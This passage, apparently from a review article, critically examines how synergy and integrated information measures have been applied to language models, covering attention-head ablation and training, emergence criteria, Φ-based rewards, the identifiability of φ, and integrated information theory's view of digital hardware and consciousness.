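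Depth doesn't obviously explain the result either. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, and suggest that the tasks in those studies needed little integration. The ranking could still predict the damage because it reflects a simpler property, such as how long a head's activity lasts. If ranking heads by that property predicted the damage equally well, the decomposition would add nothing to the prediction.

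The small effect of disturbing redundant heads also has more than one explanation. The team reasons that redundancy provides backups. Because the experiment disturbed the most redundant quarter of heads all at once, this explanation requires that copies of the information remained in other heads. Alternatively, the disturbed heads may matter little for mathematics. Disabling one copy of some known information and then all of its copies would test the backup explanation.

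### Training only the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. They did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce worked solutions. They repeated each kind of training five times.

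Under reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Hedges' g was about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half. Under supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference.

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A value of 5.0 therefore means the two sets of runs hardly overlapped, but the gain in accuracy could still be modest if accuracy varied little between runs within each group. With five runs per group, the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with random heads is about 0 to 2.8, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

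The team attributes the contrast between the two training methods to generalisation. They think reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new problems, while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do. But the training data also differed, which could account for some of the contrast. Reinforcement learning used the MATH training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used a collection called OpenMathInstruct-2. Depth is again an alternative explanation to synergy, since updating the synergistic half mostly means updating the middle layers.

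### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas draw on the language-model results to propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. AI researchers call a capability emergent when they can't trace it to any one component, but they rarely say what would prove them wrong. Some apparent jumps in ability also depend on how researchers score the task.

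They describe three tests. The first calculates the synergy that each pair of parts has about the pair's joint future, usually taking the median over all pairs. The second asks whether a large-scale feature of the system, V, predicts the system's future in a way that its individual parts can't. This is the most rigorous test, but it requires the full statistics of all the parts. The third is easier to compute:

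Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+τ)) − Σ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+τ)),

where Xₖ is the state of part k. A positive Ψ means that V predicts its own future better than the parts' separate contributions add up to. Redundancy between the parts lowers Ψ, as it lowers whole-minus-sum Φ, so a negative value doesn't rule out synergy.

A positive result, however, doesn't show that the parts interact. For two unconnected units with a memory of 0.8 and independent noise, the first test with the minimum rule gives the same false synergy as the Gaussian rule for ψ, 0.511 nats. If V is the sum of the two units, Ψ is also positive, because knowing both units makes their sum easier to predict even though they don't interact. V carries 0.511 nats about its own future and each unit carries 0.193 nats about V's future, so Ψ is 0.125 nats.

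This matters for one of the paper's main examples, an earlier experiment by Riedl. Groups of ten AI agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Both the pairwise test and Ψ were significantly above zero. V was the group's error, a sum of the guesses minus a constant, so memory in the individual agents could by itself make Ψ positive. Riedl and Rosas say the results held up in a check for such memory, which makes this explanation less likely.

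A combination of synergy and redundancy predicted how well the groups did (p = 0.014), but neither predicted it alone. Groups performed better when their members both took different roles and worked towards the same total. This result gives little reason to treat high synergy as desirable in itself.

The proposal makes claims of emergence easier to dispute because researchers must name the parts, the outcome and the time step. It leaves open which definition of redundancy to use, so two researchers could still reach different conclusions about the same system.

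### The theory's algorithm applied to text

Li tested whether Φ is higher when a language model reads better answers. The answers came from people taking theory-of-mind tests, which ask what someone else believes, intends or feels. Li gave the questions and answers to four models, including LLaMA3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and recorded the vectors each layer produced for every answer token.

The vectors had thousands of dimensions. Li adjusted them for their relation to the question, then reduced them to four dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of values that vary most. Li counted each component as on when it was above its mean, which gave 16 possible states. Li then built a transition probability matrix from successive tokens, joining several answers when one was too short, and computed Φ with PyPhi under versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory.

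Li set three conditions for treating a result as a sign of consciousness. Φ had to distinguish good answers from bad ones, do so across many questions, and explain the scores better than an ordinary summary of the same vectors. Li found no statistically significant indication of consciousness.

This negative result is little evidence for or against the theory, which doesn't predict that a computer reading a better answer will have a higher Φ. The choice of time step is also a problem, because the person who wrote the answer chose its next word, so the transition matrix describes the writer's English as well as the model. Li doesn't claim otherwise, and calls the four-component network hypothetical and the language model incapable of experience.

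Akbari and colleagues adopted Li's procedure but used the result as a reward during training. Computing Φ limited them to three components, and it worked poorly as a reward. They replaced it with intrinsic information, an earlier step in version 4.0 of the theory that involves no partition. For a present state s and a next state s′, it is

ii = p(s′ | s) log [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ],

where p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all possible present states. The value is high when s makes s′ likely and other states don't. They calculated a similar value for the previous state, added the two, and summed the result over the tokens. Because nothing in this calculation compares a whole with its parts, the reward doesn't measure integration.

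They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems with this reward and a reward for correct answers. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one and with one trained with only the reward for correct answers. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Reward | Average tokens: MATH, Countdown, GPQA | Accuracy (%): MATH, Countdown, GPQA |
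|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2,831, 1,189, 5,753 | 89, 30, 17 |
| Correct answers only | 2,930, 2,283, 5,172 | 90, 37, 40 |
| With intrinsic information, 4 components | 2,248, 1,078, 3,988 | 89, 35, 23 |
| With intrinsic information, 5 components | 2,059, 1,068, 4,846 | 89, 30, 23 |

Responses became up to 31% shorter than the untrained model's without losing accuracy, which is the result Akbari and colleagues emphasise. But adding intrinsic information to the reward lowered accuracy on GPQA to 23%, from 40% when only correct answers were rewarded.

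Sampling error may have contributed to the reward. If a state occurs only once in the data, the matrix gives its observed successor a probability of 1, so the transition looks deterministic. Shorter texts contain more such states and can score higher per token by chance. Akbari and colleagues compared their reward with one that makes the model's choices more certain, but not with a simple length penalty, so it is unclear whether intrinsic information contributes anything beyond brevity. They say that the features they reward don't imply that the model is conscious.

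### What an experiment can establish about φ

He and colleagues instead studied networks small enough to calculate φ exactly under version 4.0. They first built two networks that behave identically. In the recurrent one, each of four units turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, and follows this rule with probability 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. The other network is a feedforward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. The input is the first unit's state, and the output is the state two steps later of the first unit in the recurrent network or the third unit in the chain.

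The match follows from a short calculation. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guess and 1 for certainty, and fidelities multiply along a route. In the recurrent network, the output combines the states of units 2, 3 and 4, each of which depends on the input. The other starting states each enter twice and cancel. The overall fidelity is therefore

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155.

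The chain copies the input twice with a fidelity of 0.394 each time, so its overall fidelity is also 0.155 (0.394²). In both networks, the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.58. Yet φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and 0 in the chain, so nobody could identify the integrated network from this input and output alone, however many tests they ran. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network in their framework has a feedforward counterpart with a φ of 0 that matches its input–output behaviour at any chosen delay.

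Data from a single interior unit favour the correct network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. With data from all four interior units, reaching the same odds takes about four trials.

Failing to record even one unit can be much more serious. In one of their four-unit networks, values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits are consistent with the same recordings of the other three units. So a valid 95% confidence interval must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however long the recording, even though φ can't exceed 1.21 bits in any system of this size. Intervening on the hidden unit can resolve this kind of ambiguity. This warning applies even more strongly to Li's four components, because they preserve only a small part of what the model's vectors contain.

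Even with complete access to a network, φ can jump. It is the total loss across the cut that loses the least per severed connection, and a small change in the network can switch which cut that is. Normalisation causes the same instability in the search for the minimum information partition. In one case, an arbitrarily small change in a single unit's reliability reduces φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. A search through 400 random four-unit networks found 849 jumps, nearly all of which changed φ by at least a quarter.

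Near a jump, confirming a claim takes a great deal of data, even when the claim is true by a wide margin. Let D be the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. Any procedure that always confirms a true claim and confirms a false one at most 5% of the time needs at least ln 20 / D trials on average. In one example, the claim is that φ exceeds 0.5 bits. It does so by 0.39 bits, but D is only 0.594h², where h is the distance to the jump. At h = 0.01, the minimum is about 50,000 trials, and halving h quadruples that number.

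The team also ran experiments on language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, for example about whether two or three attention heads are enough to carry an answer. Nobody has calculated φ for a network of that size.

### Why the theory looks at the hardware

According to integrated information theory, even an exact φ for a language model's attention heads would not show whether the computer running it is conscious. The theory assigns consciousness to physical systems, described at whichever units, states and time steps give the highest φ, so an analyst can't choose others for convenience. Attention heads and experts are parts of a calculation. The physical parts are the transistors and wires that carry it out, which can also run other programs, such as a spreadsheet.

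Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulating a brain doesn't acquire the brain's consciousness, just as one simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. The physical computer might have some integrated information, but they suspect that it would break down into many small systems with low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit connects to few others.

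Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning on small examples in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They compared systems of simple on/off units with a basic computer that simulated them exactly. According to the theory, the computer could do the same things as the system it simulated without having the same experience, whichever function the system performed. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, and possibly simulate the neurons in their brain, without reproducing their experience.

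Separately from these estimates, the theory assigns a φ of 0 to purely feedforward systems. A transformer's calculation for a single token is feedforward, so a machine physically wired that way, with one component for each step, would have a φ of 0. But ordinary chips contain feedback circuits whatever software they run, so the absence of loops in a model's diagram doesn't show that the chip's φ is 0. Similarly, simulating He and colleagues' recurrent network on a laptop wouldn't give the laptop a φ of 0.28 bits.

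The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) maintains that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense. So if the same language model ran on an ordinary computer and on a machine built like a brain, the ΦID values for its heads would be identical, but the theory would imply different conclusions about whether each machine is conscious.

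Researchers still have to infer how low Φ is in an ordinary computer from small examples and general features of circuits. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. They also object that Φ isn't well defined for brains, and this objection would apply to chips whenever some description of them has memory.

Other views of consciousness give different reasons for discounting these numbers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalism holds that consciousness requires a living substrate, which would exclude today's AI systems however integrated they are. Computational functionalism holds that the right computations are enough for consciousness. A functionalist would therefore look at the software, as the studies of heads and tokens do, but would need a reason to think that synergy or Φ identifies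 the right computations.

Functionalists also object to what the theory implies about simulations. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan considers a brain and a digital simulation that works in the same way. According to the theory, even a flawless simulation would not be conscious, although it would describe its experiences in the same words as the person. Talking to the person or the simulation could not show that the theory is right about this difference.

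A related objection, the unfolding argument, is that a feedforward network can reproduce a recurrent one's behaviour. If behaviour is the only evidence for consciousness, no experiment can support a theory on which the two networks differ in consciousness. In reply, He and colleagues argue that internal recordings and interventions can tell the networks apart. This answers the claim that nobody can test which network has the higher φ, but it doesn't show that this network is conscious, because that depends on whether the theory is true.
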